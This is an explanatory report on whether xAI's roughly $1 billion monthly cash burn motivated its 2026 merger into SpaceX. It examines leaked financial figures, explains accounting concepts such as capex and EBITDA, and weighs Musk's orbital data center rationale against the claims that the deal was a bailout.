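# xAI's cash burn as a financial motive for its merger into SpaceX

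## The companies, the merger and the terms needed to read their accounts

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX paid in its own shares, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. News reports at the time said that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in. Many commentators concluded that Musk had merged the companies so that SpaceX, with its profitable satellite internet service Starlink, could pay for xAI. Musk gave a different reason, which was to build data centers in orbit. Both companies were private, so outsiders relied mostly on leaks until SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 20 May 2026. A Form S-1 contains the prospectus that a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

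### The companies

xAI makes Grok, a family of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk helped to found OpenAI, and his dislike of it is part of what led him to start a rival, according to Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which Musk had acquired in October 2022. X came with advertising and subscription revenue, a constant supply of posts for Grok to draw on, and about $12 billion of debt. Most of the audience is X's too. Around 550 million people a month were using Grok or X in early 2026, by the count in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus dated 3 June, and 117 million of them used Grok's AI features.

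Training a frontier model, one meant to match the most capable in the world, takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and running it for users takes more. xAI rents some of this capacity but has built much of its own at its Colossus and Colossus II data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX says the first cluster of chips took 122 days to bring online at Colossus and 91 at Colossus II, compared with roughly two years for an ordinary new 100-megawatt data center. By the end of March 2026, the installed chips could draw about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Condon and O'Brien reported that Mississippi officials had announced in January that xAI would spend $20 billion on another site nearby. Building this quickly means xAI has to pay for its data centers sooner, while SpaceX expects the AI business to take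 several years to reach sustained positive earnings, even before depreciation is deducted.

SpaceX was founded in 2002. Since 2023 it has carried more than 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year, mostly on its reusable Falcon rockets. Only 43 of its 165 Falcon launches in 2025 were for customers, and the rest mainly carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service. Starlink has about 9,600 satellites in low orbit and had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, twice as many as a year before. SpaceX was also paying to develop Starship, a much larger rocket that it needs for its next generation of satellites and for any data centers in space, so it needed Starlink's money for Starship as well as xAI.

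Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI and held a majority of the votes in each, though the companies had separate lawyers. Gibson Dunn & Crutcher represented SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell represented xAI, according to *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026). Musk had combined his companies before, when his car maker Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar energy company whose board he chaired, about a decade earlier. Tesla also put $2 billion into xAI shortly before the merger, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). In October 2026, committees of the SpaceX and Tesla boards were reviewing a merger of the two companies but had not agreed on terms, according to *SpaceX Swings to $4.4 Billion Profit as Tesla Merger Review Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

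### The merger and what it did to the accounts

The merger was a share exchange. xAI's owners received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. The companies did not announce the terms, but Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The exchange itself brought xAI no cash, but it gave xAI an owner with other businesses and better access to lenders and investors. SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. xAI has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

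Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, US accounting rules treat their merger as a reorganization. SpaceX therefore restated its results for 2023, 2024 and 2025 as though it had owned xAI and X throughout, and carried over their assets at the old book values. It reports three segments: Space (rockets and spacecraft), Connectivity (Starlink) and AI (xAI and X together, renamed Super Intelligence later in 2026). It gives no separate accounts for xAI, so the closest audited figure to xAI's cash burn also includes X, the social network. This applies even to 2023 and 2024, when xAI did not yet own X.

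### Cash burn, operating loss and adjusted EBITDA

Press reports about the merger used "burn", "loss" and "profit" loosely, but the three can be very different for a company that buys a lot of equipment. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of AI chips on the first day of the year and pays in cash. Over the year, its customers pay it $3 billion, and it spends $2 billion on staff, electricity and other running costs. It therefore earns $1 billion before the cost of the chips.

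The $10 billion is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, data centers and power plants. Cash burn is the cash a company spends, including capex, beyond what its business takes in. This company took in $3 billion and spent $12 billion, so it burned $9 billion.

The company's operating loss is far smaller than its cash burn. An operating loss is the amount by which running costs exceed revenue. Accountants do not count the full price of new equipment as a running cost when the company buys it, but spread it over the years of use. Each year's share, called depreciation, counts as a cost but takes no cash out of the company that year. Over five years, $10 billion of chips gives depreciation of $2 billion a year. Revenue of $3 billion, less $2 billion of cash costs and $2 billion of depreciation, leaves an operating loss of $1 billion,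 compared with $9 billion of cash burned in the same twelve months.

The company's EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, is a positive $1 billion here because it leaves out depreciation. (Amortization is the equivalent of depreciation for intangible assets such as brands.) SpaceX uses its own variant, segment adjusted EBITDA, for each division. It starts with the division's operating result and adds back depreciation, amortization, share-based pay, restructuring charges and impairments, which are write-downs of assets that have lost value.

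The company's second year depends on whether it keeps buying. The table adds two versions of that year, both with the same revenue and running costs as the first year.

| $ billion | Year 1: buys $10 billion of chips | Year 2: buys none | Year 2: buys $20 billion more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Depreciation | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Operating result | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Capex | 10 | 0 | 20 |
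| Cash left after capex | −9 | +1 | −19 |

If the company never buys another chip, the gap between its cash burn and its operating losses closes over five years. It burns $9 billion in the first year and takes in $1 billion in each of the next four, for a net outflow of $5 billion, which equals five yearly operating losses of $1 billion. If it buys more chips every year, its burn stays far above its losses. Burn then shows how much money the company must find, but is a poor guide to how much it has lost for good, because some of the cash has bought chips that may still earn something.

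In practice, these numbers also depend on depreciation schedules, payment timing and financing. SpaceX depreciates servers and networking equipment over five to six years and data center infrastructure over 20 to 25. Depreciating the invented company's chips over six years instead of five would cut its operating loss to about $0.7 billion without changing its burn. SpaceX's capex figures count equipment when the company pays for it, and at the end of 2025 the combined company had $7.1 billion of equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for. Leasing chips, as xAI does with some of its equipment, spreads the payments over the life of the lease. Borrowing does not reduce burn. If the invented company had borrowed the $10 billion, it would still have burned $9 billion plus interest, and would have to repay the loan.

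SpaceX's cash flow statement covers the whole company, but capex and adjusted EBITDA are available for each segment, so subtracting a segment's capex from its adjusted EBITDA gives an estimate of its burn. In the example, $1 billion minus $10 billion gives the correct answer of minus $9 billion, but the method is less exact for real companies. For SpaceX as a whole, adjusted EBITDA was close to cash from operations in 2025 ($6.6 billion and $6.8 billion) and less close in 2023 ($3.8 billion and $4.5 billion). The figures agree partly because rocket and Starlink customers pay in advance, which offsets the interest that adjusted EBITDA leaves out. xAI and X had heavy debts and less help from advance payments, so the method probably understates the AI segment's burn somewhat.

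Starlink's adjusted EBITDA calls for the same caution. It is what the service earns before SpaceX pays to build and launch new satellites, because that spending counts as capex. The satellites wear out, and SpaceX depreciates the broadband ones over five years.

### Three claims inside one explanation

Futurum Group's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, a note from a technology research firm, is typical of how commentators explained the deal. In a few sentences, it cites xAI's reported burn of about $1 billion a month and SpaceX's estimated 2025 profit of $8 billion, then concludes that the financial rationale was "pretty clear". This argument combines three claims that could each be true or false independently of the others: that xAI was burning cash at that rate, that SpaceX could cover it, and that this is why the merger happened.

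Audited accounts can come close to settling how much cash xAI burned. Some uncertainty remains because the accounts put xAI and X in the same segment, and because that segment has no separate cash flow statement, so its burn has to be estimated.

Whether SpaceX could cover xAI's burn depends on the amounts involved and on what "cover" means. The $8 billion profit figure comes from a Reuters report citing two people familiar with SpaceX's finances, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated it along with revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. "Profit" here might mean EBITDA, operating profit or net income, which differ by billions for a company with thousands of satellites to depreciate. "Cover" might mean that SpaceX pays xAI's bills out of Starlink's earnings, or that it uses those earnings to persuade lenders and investors to pay them. In October 2026 SpaceX borrowed $40 billion to buy AI chips,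 and Musk cited revenue from Starlink and rocket launches as key factors, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs*. A business can support a loan of that size while earning far less than the chips cost.

The claim about motive is much harder to establish because it implies that Musk would not have merged the two companies, at least not in February 2026, if xAI had been covering its own costs. No set of accounts can show that. In an ordinary takeover, two independent sides bargain, must justify the price to their own shareholders, and often leave a record of their reasons, but here Musk held the majority of votes on both sides.

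The financial facts also fit more than one motive for the merger. Musk could have wanted to put data centers in orbit, to show investors an AI business before a share sale, to protect the people who had backed xAI, or all of these at once. A merger is not the only remedy for a high burn rate, either. xAI had raised $20 billion from investors just before the deal, and a company short of cash can try to raise more, borrow more or build less.

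People close to the companies saw the merger as a rescue. An xAI investor told the *Financial Times*, as Semafor relayed, that "there wasn't a choice, he couldn't leave xAI alone". The investor had a stake in the outcome, and the reason they gave was that xAI was losing to its rivals, which can lead to running out of money but is a separate problem. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) also discussed xAI's debts alongside its scant revenue and well-funded competitors.

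xAI's cash burn could have been a motive for the merger even if SpaceX's own earnings could not cover xAI's costs, because Musk may have merged the companies to fund xAI with money that SpaceX still had to raise.

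## Leaked figures: where "$1 billion a month" came from

The claim that xAI was burning $1 billion a month predates the merger by more than seven months. *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt* (Arroyo and Shah, 2025), a Bloomberg report from June 2025, attributed it to people briefed on xAI's finances. In January 2026, Bloomberg published a second set of figures, from internal documents, that implied a slightly different rate.

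### The June 2025 forecast

At the time of the first report, xAI was trying to raise $9.3 billion, of which $4.3 billion would come from selling shares and $5 billion from debt that Morgan Stanley was helping it sell. Some investors had hesitated over the first terms of the debt, and xAI gave a selected group of them more detail about its finances in answer to their questions. Arroyo and Shah drew partly on details that xAI had shared with investors. This makes the burn figure somewhat more credible, because a company trying to borrow has no obvious reason to exaggerate how fast it spends. xAI's forecasts deserve less trust. It told investors to expect revenue of $500 million in 2025 and more than $2 billion in 2026, and it projected that it would be profitable by 2027.

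The most specific figure behind the monthly rate was xAI's forecast that it would burn about $13 billion in 2025, an average of about $1.08 billion a month. The year was not yet half over, so most of that money was still unspent.

xAI measured the $13 billion as levered cash flow. This is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs, its capex and whatever it owes its lenders in the period, which usually means interest and any loan repayments that fall due. ("Levered" refers to debt.) The measure is close to cash burn but a little wider, because repaying a loan counts as an outflow. Some analysts also count new borrowing as cash coming in, which makes the outflow look smaller. Arroyo and Shah did not give xAI's formula.

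Dividing by twelve also hides how uneven the spending was. xAI planned to spend more than half of the $9.3 billion within three months of raising it, which is more than $1.55 billion a month. The company had raised $14 billion from shareholders since 2023 and had about $4 billion of it left, nearly all of which it expected to spend in the second quarter of 2025. Arroyo and Shah dated the $4 billion to the beginning of the first quarter, but Crouse (2025), in *Elon Musk Denies xAI Burns $1B a Month, Says It’s ‘Nonsense’*, dated it to March. March fits the other figures better, because if xAI had held only $4 billion on 1 January and burned $1 billion a month, it would have had about $1 billion left to spend in the second quarter, unless new money had come in.

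Replying to a post on X about the article, Musk wrote that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense". A spokesperson for xAI declined to comment. In the words Arroyo and Shah quoted, Musk did not identify an error or offer another figure. He may have been disputing the rate, the forecast or the suggestion that xAI was in trouble, so his denial is hard to weigh against figures that xAI had apparently given its own investors.

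The number also changed meaning as other outlets repeated it. The Decoder's *xAI expects $13 billion losses in 2025 with just $500 million revenue* reported a forecast of cash burn as a forecast of losses. Later leaks showed that xAI's net losses that year were running at less than half that rate.

### The January 2026 documents

Bloomberg's second report covered the first nine months of 2025 and gave results, whereas the first had given mostly forecasts. According to the version reprinted in The Irish Times, *Musk’s xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss*, Bloomberg had reviewed internal documents and spoken to people who knew what executives had said on a call with investors. From January to September, xAI spent $7.8 billion in cash and had an EBITDA loss of $2.4 billion. In the third quarter, it made a net loss of $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million, nearly twice the previous quarter's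 revenue.

Some of these results were worse than xAI had told investors to expect. It had projected an EBITDA loss of $2.2 billion for all of 2025 but exceeded that by September. Its revenue for those nine months was a little over $200 million, so it needed almost $300 million in the last quarter to reach the $500 million it had forecast in June. If xAI misjudged its revenue and running costs by this much, the $13 billion is better read as a spending plan than as a measurement.

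The third-quarter net loss is a poor measure of cash burn. It comes to about $0.49 billion a month, roughly half the headline figure, because it includes the cost of chips and buildings only as they depreciate. It also includes interest and other non-operating items. *OpenAI Isn't Alone* (Malik, 2026) cites a quarterly operating loss of $922 million from the same Bloomberg report, so more than $500 million of the net loss came from those non-operating items.

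Bloomberg described xAI's cash spending in two ways in the same article, first as $7.8 billion of cash that xAI spent, and later as almost $8 billion of cash that it used "on investments". If the $7.8 billion covers all spending, xAI spent $0.87 billion a month over the nine months. But company accounts normally separate the cash used to run the business from the cash used for investments, which for a company like xAI means mostly data centers and chips. If the $7.8 billion covers only investments, the cost of running the business has to be added. The $2.4 billion EBITDA loss is a rough stand-in for that cost, and including it gives (7.8 + 2.4) ÷ 9 = $1.13 billion a month.

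This sum is uncertain because Bloomberg did not publish the cash flow statement, and the $7.8 billion may have been the total after all. "Investments" can also include purchases of government bonds, which are not cash burn. EBITDA is not a cash measure either. It leaves out interest, which would raise the burn, and may deduct share-based pay, which uses no cash. xAI's share-based pay came to almost $160 million over the nine months, too little to change the result much.

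Another leak supports the higher reading. According to Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Century Merger"* (2026), a summary from a Chinese financial news service, the technology news site The Information reported at the time of the merger that xAI had burned about $9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or $1.06 billion a month. That figure is $1.7 billion too high if xAI burned only $7.8 billion in total, but if the $7.8 billion was investment alone, the difference is a plausible cash cost for everything else. That cost is less than the EBITDA loss, but xAI may have paid some suppliers late, and in June it had been expecting a $650 million rebate from a manufacturer.

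| Figure | Period in 2025 | Total, $ billion | $ billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast levered cash flow (Arroyo and Shah) | Full year | 13 | 1.08 |
| Cash spent, possibly on investments only (The Irish Times) | January to September | 7.8 | 0.87 |
| The same plus the EBITDA loss | January to September | 10.2 | 1.13 |
| Cash burned (The Information, through Wallstreetcn) | January to September | 9.5 | 1.06 |
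| Net loss (The Irish Times) | July to September | 1.46 | 0.49 |

The four cash figures all round to about $1 billion a month, so the number in the headlines was a fair average for most of 2025. How xAI spent the money also bears on the motive for the merger, because a company can cut investment faster than it can cut losses on its existing business. On the higher reading, about three quarters of the money went into investments, mainly data centers and equipment. xAI could have slowed its burn by building less, but it would then have had less computing power to catch up with its rivals.

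### The $20 billion that xAI had just raised

A high burn rate is urgent only when the money is running out, and xAI had just raised $20 billion. xAI (2026) announced on 6 January that it had completed the funding round, which exceeded its target by $5 billion and included Nvidia, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors. The announcement gave no valuation, and Silberling (2026) noted in *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding* that xAI did not say whether the money was equity or debt. A few days later, Bloomberg described it as equity and put the company's value at $230 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla received preferred stock for its share of the round, which is consistent with equity.

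Bloomberg wrote that the cash would "presumably power the company for the next year or more", because people familiar with xAI's finances said it was still spending under $1 billion a month on investments. At $0.87 billion a month, $20 billion would last 23 months, and at $1.13 billion it would last almost 18. On these figures, xAI was in no danger of running out of money in February 2026. This counts against the idea that Musk had to rescue it that month, but he may still have worried about how to pay for later years.

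The estimate also assumed that spending would stay near its 2025 level, but xAI was preparing to spend faster. Its executives told investors it had the resources to keep spending aggressively. It had just bought a third building in the Memphis area, which Musk said would take its computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, and its planned site in Mississippi was to cost as much as the funding round. Some of xAI's expansion would not appear in its own cash spending. It had worked with the investment firms Valor and Apollo on a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to buy Nvidia chips, and expected to do more such deals.

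By January xAI had raised at least $40 billion in equity, compared with $14 billion up to June 2025, so investors had put in around $26 billion in roughly seven months. A company that can do this does not need a merger to raise its next few billion, but it was less certain that xAI could keep doing it. Tim Farrar, who runs the satellite research firm TMF Associates, said people were pouring money into AI companies but "may change their minds in six or 12 months", according to remarks relayed by Wallstreetcn. If Musk shared that worry, he had a financial reason to merge the companies while xAI still had plenty of cash.

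### How the figure reached the merger coverage

Many articles about the merger's announcement in February included the monthly figure, usually citing Bloomberg or no source. The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* credited Bloomberg with "roughly $1 billion every month" and argued that the burn rate probably explained the deal. The Verge Today wrote that Bloomberg had "recently reported" a burn of about $1 billion a month, and listed building data centers and recruiting talent among the causes. Bloomberg had named the same two causes in January, but the $1 billion figure is closer to its June report. IFR, a capital markets trade publication, gave "about US$1bn a month" without a source in *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026).

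Bloomberg was more careful in a later analysis, which NDTV carried after the merger as *Elon Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic*. It put the burn at "nearly $1 billion a month" on data centers, chips and other investments. This matches the January documents and may leave out the cost of running the business for the same reason. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) reported only that xAI was "said to be losing crushing amounts of cash".

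Other articles confused burn with losses. Gülen (2026), in *Analysts label SpaceX-xAI merger as an "instant bailout" for Musk's AI firm*, wrote that xAI "loses roughly $1 billion per month" and then cited its net loss of $1.46 billion for a quarter. Losses of $1 billion a month would add up to $3 billion a quarter. Both numbers can be right only if the first is cash burn, most of which bought equipment that xAI still had.

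Later coverage mostly omitted Bloomberg's estimate of how long the new money would last. The Decoder mentioned the $20 billion round and its valuation but not the year or more of spending it was supposed to cover. IFR mentioned the round only to explain that Tesla had contributed, and quoted an investor who said xAI "can't finance itself". GMT Eight's *xAI’s Space Ambitions Mask a Near-Term Cash Crunch* (2026) left the round out, although a company with $20 billion of new money is not in an obvious near-term crunch. Without that estimate, the burn rate makes the merger look far more urgent than Bloomberg's January report did.

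The Information seems to have had new sources. Its own reporting on the merger drew on one person on a call with SpaceX investors and another briefed on it, and both Wallstreetcn and GMT Eight credited it with the $9.5 billion figure. The *Financial Times* also had its own source, the xAI investor who saw the merger as unavoidable, but that remark is not evidence for any monthly burn rate.

The Information's figure may not be fully independent of Bloomberg's. Wallstreetcn reported it alongside revenue of about $210 million for the nine months, which matches the "over $200 million" in Bloomberg's documents, so both newsrooms may have seen the same accounts. In that case, their agreement makes copying errors less likely but doesn't confirm that the accounts were accurate.

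### What the investor documents can establish

Documents prepared for investors are better evidence than an anonymous estimate. A company that gives its shareholders false results risks being sued by them, and xAI's figures were unflattering enough that it had little to gain from inventing them. The documents are good evidence that xAI was spending billions more than it earned and that equipment was the largest cost, but no outsider could check them at the time. Reuters could not immediately verify the January report, according to RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*, and xAI answered its request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies". News outlets also gave different dates for the earlier $1 billion loss, which Bloomberg placed in the first quarter and RTÉ in the three months just before the third quarter.

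It is also unclear which businesses the leaked figures cover. By the third quarter of 2025, the parent company, xAI Holdings, owned both the AI business and X. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that their combined annualized revenue was about $3.8 billion at the end of the year. That is more than $900 million a quarter, so the leaked revenue figure of $107 million almost certainly excludes X's advertising and subscriptions. Sacra describes the $107 million as covering the merged company, but also notes that it fits the AI business alone.

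The spending figures may or may not leave out X too. If they include X's costs but not its revenue, they overstate the combined company's burn. If they leave X out entirely, they may also miss the interest on X's debt. These errors are probably too small to change the rough figure of $1 billion a month, but they could easily account for the difference between $0.87 billion and $1.13 billion.

The documents contain little about motive. They show what xAI told investors, and in January it told them it could afford to keep spending.

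The detailed leaked results also stop in September 2025, four months before the merger, when xAI was still adding data centers. According to Digital Applied's *xAI Burned $6.4B Last Year* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus showed capital spending of $12.7 billion for the AI segment in 2025. If the leaked $7.8 billion covers the same kind of spending, xAI and X spent another $4.9 billion in the last three months of the year, or about $1.6 billion a month. The $1 billion a month figure may therefore have been too low by the time commentators used it to explain the merger.

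## Public statements: orbital data centers or a lifeline for xAI

In a memo that SpaceX posted on its website on 2 February 2026, Musk said the reason for the merger was that AI needs data centers in orbit and SpaceX can put them there. Many journalists and investors thought the real reason was that xAI needed money. Musk's account is first-hand, but he had an interest in how the deal looked. Nearly everyone who doubted him was inferring his reasons from the companies' finances.

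### Musk's argument for orbital data centers

Musk's first argument was about electricity. AI relies on large data centers that need a great deal of power and cooling, and in a passage that Berg quoted, Musk wrote that demand "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term" without hardship for communities and the environment. SpaceX later supported this argument in its prospectus with figures showing that US electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while data centers were adding to demand.

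Musk's solution was to power data centers in orbit with sunlight. In some orbits, a satellite's solar panels receive near-constant sunlight that isn't weakened by clouds or the atmosphere. SpaceX says panels in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy as panels of the same area on the ground. Musk also expected the satellites to cost little to operate or maintain.

Musk was counting on Starship to launch the satellites. According to Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI*, he described hourly flights carrying 200 tons each, which would add up to about 1.75 million tons a year. By comparison, SpaceX put about 2,200 tons into orbit in all of 2025. Each ton of satellites would provide 100 kilowatts of computing, according to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space-based data centers*. A million tons would add 100 gigawatts, about 100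 times what xAI's installed chips could draw in March 2026.

Musk concluded that the companies belonged together as "the most ambitious, vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth", meaning one that handles every stage of production itself. SpaceX has the rockets, the satellite factories and the Starlink network to carry data back to the ground, while xAI has the AI models and experience running huge data centers. But Telecompetitor pointed out that the post didn't explain why the acquisition was necessary or what exactly xAI would do. Gerut noted that Musk didn't even mention Grok, xAI's main product. Musk made a case for orbital data centers but didn't explain why SpaceX, which would launch them, should own a company that uses them.

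### Cheap orbital computing in two to three years

In the memo, Musk estimated that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space" (quoted in Urwin, 2026, *Is SpaceX’s xAI Acquisition a Moonshot or a Bailout?*). People can check this forecast between February 2028 and February 2029.

Four months later, SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Awesome Capital's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) cites two people who attended investor presentations as saying that executives were hoping to launch the first demonstrations by late 2027. For Musk's forecast to come true, SpaceX would have to start on time and then undercut data centers on Earth within about a year. Starlink, a simpler system, took up to three years after its first satellite launch in 2019 to solve its technical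 and production problems, by SpaceX's account.

The prospectus is also much vaguer about cost. In it, SpaceX said orbital data centers could "eventually" become cheaper than those on Earth, but warned that AI satellites at scale would need a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense and that the whole effort might never be commercially viable. By then, Starship had flown 12 tests without delivering a payload to orbit. It was already behind schedule when Musk wrote the memo, according to Mogensen in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*. The warnings show that SpaceX was unwilling to promise investors what Musk had told the public, but not that it had lost confidence in the plan, since companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

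According to The Next Web, Google's analysis suggests that launch costs may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point the cost of data centers in space would be comparable to that of energy on Earth. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. That target would meet Google's threshold, but Google expects launch costs to fall that far about six years later than Musk's forecast requires.

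Others doubted the scale of the plan. SpaceX had asked regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites. If each lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, and analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson called the necessary investment "simply enormous". Gülen reported their figure as 200,000 launches, but it is almost certainly a number of satellites, since one rocket carries many. Cooling is hard too, because a satellite can only shed heat by radiating it away. Gülen cited an engineering analysis which found that a gigawatt of computing would need over 14,000 times the radiator capacity of the International Space Station. Jim Cashel, who has written a book about global broadband, told Cosmic Log that the million figure was "convenient for publicity and the IPO, and essentially fantasy at this point". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's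 first sale of shares to the public.)

Even so, Musk may well believe in orbital data centers. Google intends to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and the rocket company Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites. Building on the ground is also difficult. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* cites waits of three to five years to connect a data center to the grid, although xAI got its first cluster running in a few months.

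Musk also accepted a pay deal tied to orbital computing. In March 2026 he gave up about 25 million SpaceX shares that he had already earned under an xAI award, worth $3.4 billion at the expected listing price of $135. In return he received 302 million restricted shares, which he earns only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Giving up that much stock suggests that his interest in orbital computing is sincere, although he can vote the restricted shares before he earns them. But the target is 1,000 times the 100 gigawatts a year in the memo, so the award is evidence of a very long-term ambition, not of a plan that needed xAI in February 2026.

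### Whether the plan needed a merger

SpaceX already launches satellites for customers it does not own. Without merging, it could have sold launches to xAI, or built the satellites itself and rented their computing power to xAI. After the merger, it made a similar rental deal for computing power on the ground when Anthropic, one of xAI's direct competitors, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use chips at Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX is also working with Tesla and Intel, neither of which it owns, on the chips it wants to make for its satellites, though its agreement with Tesla is so far only a general framework. Google's orbital project is a partnership with the satellite company Planet Labs. Musk's companies already shared staff and resources, as Urwin pointed out, and could have continued to do so.

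A merger has some advantages over a contract. Nobody has built an orbital data center at scale, so SpaceX and xAI would have struggled to agree on a price, a delivery date or who should pay if Starship was late. Engineers can also design a satellite and its chips together more easily inside one company. Sacra adds that the combined company can collect the revenue from launches, connectivity and computing instead of dividing it among several firms.

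Musk controlled both companies, so he could already tell their engineers to work together, but he could not easily move large sums between them. Each had other shareholders who might object if their company got the worse side of a deal. The merger removed most of that problem. Even if Musk's only goal was to put data centers in orbit, his main gain from merging was financial, because SpaceX could pay for xAI's part of the work without negotiating a price.

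The orbital plan also doesn't explain why the companies merged when they did. The first demonstrations were almost two years away, so the companies could have started with a joint development agreement and merged later if the plan worked.

### Who called the merger a rescue, and how they knew

The bluntest remark came from the xAI investor who told the *Financial Times* that Musk had no choice. Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) quotes the investor more fully, as calling the deal "a win for both, but net a bigger win for xAI shareholders". They said that Google and OpenAI were dominating among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, and that xAI "on its own" was "not that good". The investor was about to swap xAI shares for SpaceX shares and so stood to gain, but people rarely criticize their own investments unless they believe the criticism. The remark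 is good evidence that some of xAI's backers thought it was losing, but weaker evidence about Musk, because the investor was describing xAI's position and cited nothing Musk had said.

In *Elon Musk's grand vision comes into focus with SpaceX-xAI deal* (2026), Axios called the merger "something of a lucrative bailout" for xAI's investors. This was the outlet's own judgment. Its unnamed source, an investor in both companies, only called xAI "a money-burning laggard". If SpaceX overpaid, that investor would lose on SpaceX shares some of what they gained on xAI shares, so they had less reason than most to take a side. They too were talking about xAI's finances, not Musk's reasons for the merger.

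On the morning of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Is Said in Advanced Talks to Combine SpaceX, xAI* (2026) cited sources close to the negotiations who confirmed the talks. The article also said that Musk's AI plans had become too expensive "for any one of his entities to shoulder alone", but this was the reporters' interpretation. Two days later, Bloomberg called the merger a "lifeline", citing xAI's debts, its stronger rivals, regulators' interest in Grok's sexualized images, and its small revenue, which came largely from Musk's other businesses.

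The New York Times reported what Musk had told his staff. According to Urwin, he gave employees of both companies the same forecast about cheap computing in space, and xAI's staff received a separate email saying that most of their jobs were safe. Musk therefore gave employees the official reason too, but an email to thousands of people is weak evidence of his private motives.

Martin Peers, co-executive editor of The Information, was the most certain, writing that "there's no question this move is financially motivated" in a passage that Cosmic Log quoted. He argued that Musk, like other AI founders, had to compete with Google and Meta and their huge advertising profits. This is a reasonable inference from how the industry works, but it would apply to any AI startup and does not show what decided this deal. The Information also had a source on a call between SpaceX's chief financial officer,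 Bret Johnsen, and about 100 investors, but its reporting from that call was about the share sale, which Johnsen said the merger would not delay.

The word "bailout" spread on even less evidence. Gülen attributed the phrase "instant bailout" to analysts but named none of them. The Next Web's *SpaceX and xAI*, an opinion piece, called the merger "a bailout disguised as synergy" and cited no one with knowledge of the deal. Most of the people who reached this conclusion started from the same leaked burn rate, so their agreement is not strong evidence for it.

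### A better share sale, an exit for investors and simpler control

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI business could make those shares more attractive. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Axios that investors could now value SpaceX as a provider of critical infrastructure with a platform business, not just as a rocket maker. In its prospectus, SpaceX claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent, was in AI. It could hardly have claimed most of that AI market without xAI.

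Michael Sobel, whose firm buys stakes in private companies, said investors would have been "super stoked" about a "clean SpaceX IPO" but were more hesitant about a combination of companies. If Musk wanted to impress the stock market, he was betting that AI's appeal to investors would outweigh xAI's losses.

The merger also made it easier for xAI's backers to sell their stakes. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and xAI's would have been harder still if it had kept falling behind. The merger turned them into shares of a company that planned to list within months, and xAI's employees could sell theirs back for cash, according to The Decoder. Axios compared this with xAI's purchase of X, which had done much the same for the people who helped Musk buy Twitter. In late 2023 Musk had told Axios, "I have never lost money for those who invest in me." He would need investors again, so he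 had a practical reason to keep that record.

Another possible motive was to make the companies easier to control. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the liability of directors and officers, relayed the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's point that a public company merging with another Musk-controlled company would normally need a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure, and that someone would probably sue. As a private company, SpaceX could move much faster. On the morning of 2 February, Bloomberg's sources still said the talks might drag on or collapse, but SpaceX announced the deal that day. Ross Gerber, an investment adviser who follows Musk's companies, joked that Musk had made the deal after "a short negotiation with himself". According to the merger agreement, SpaceX's *Exhibit 2.1*, xAI's only director approved the merger, and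 SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously.

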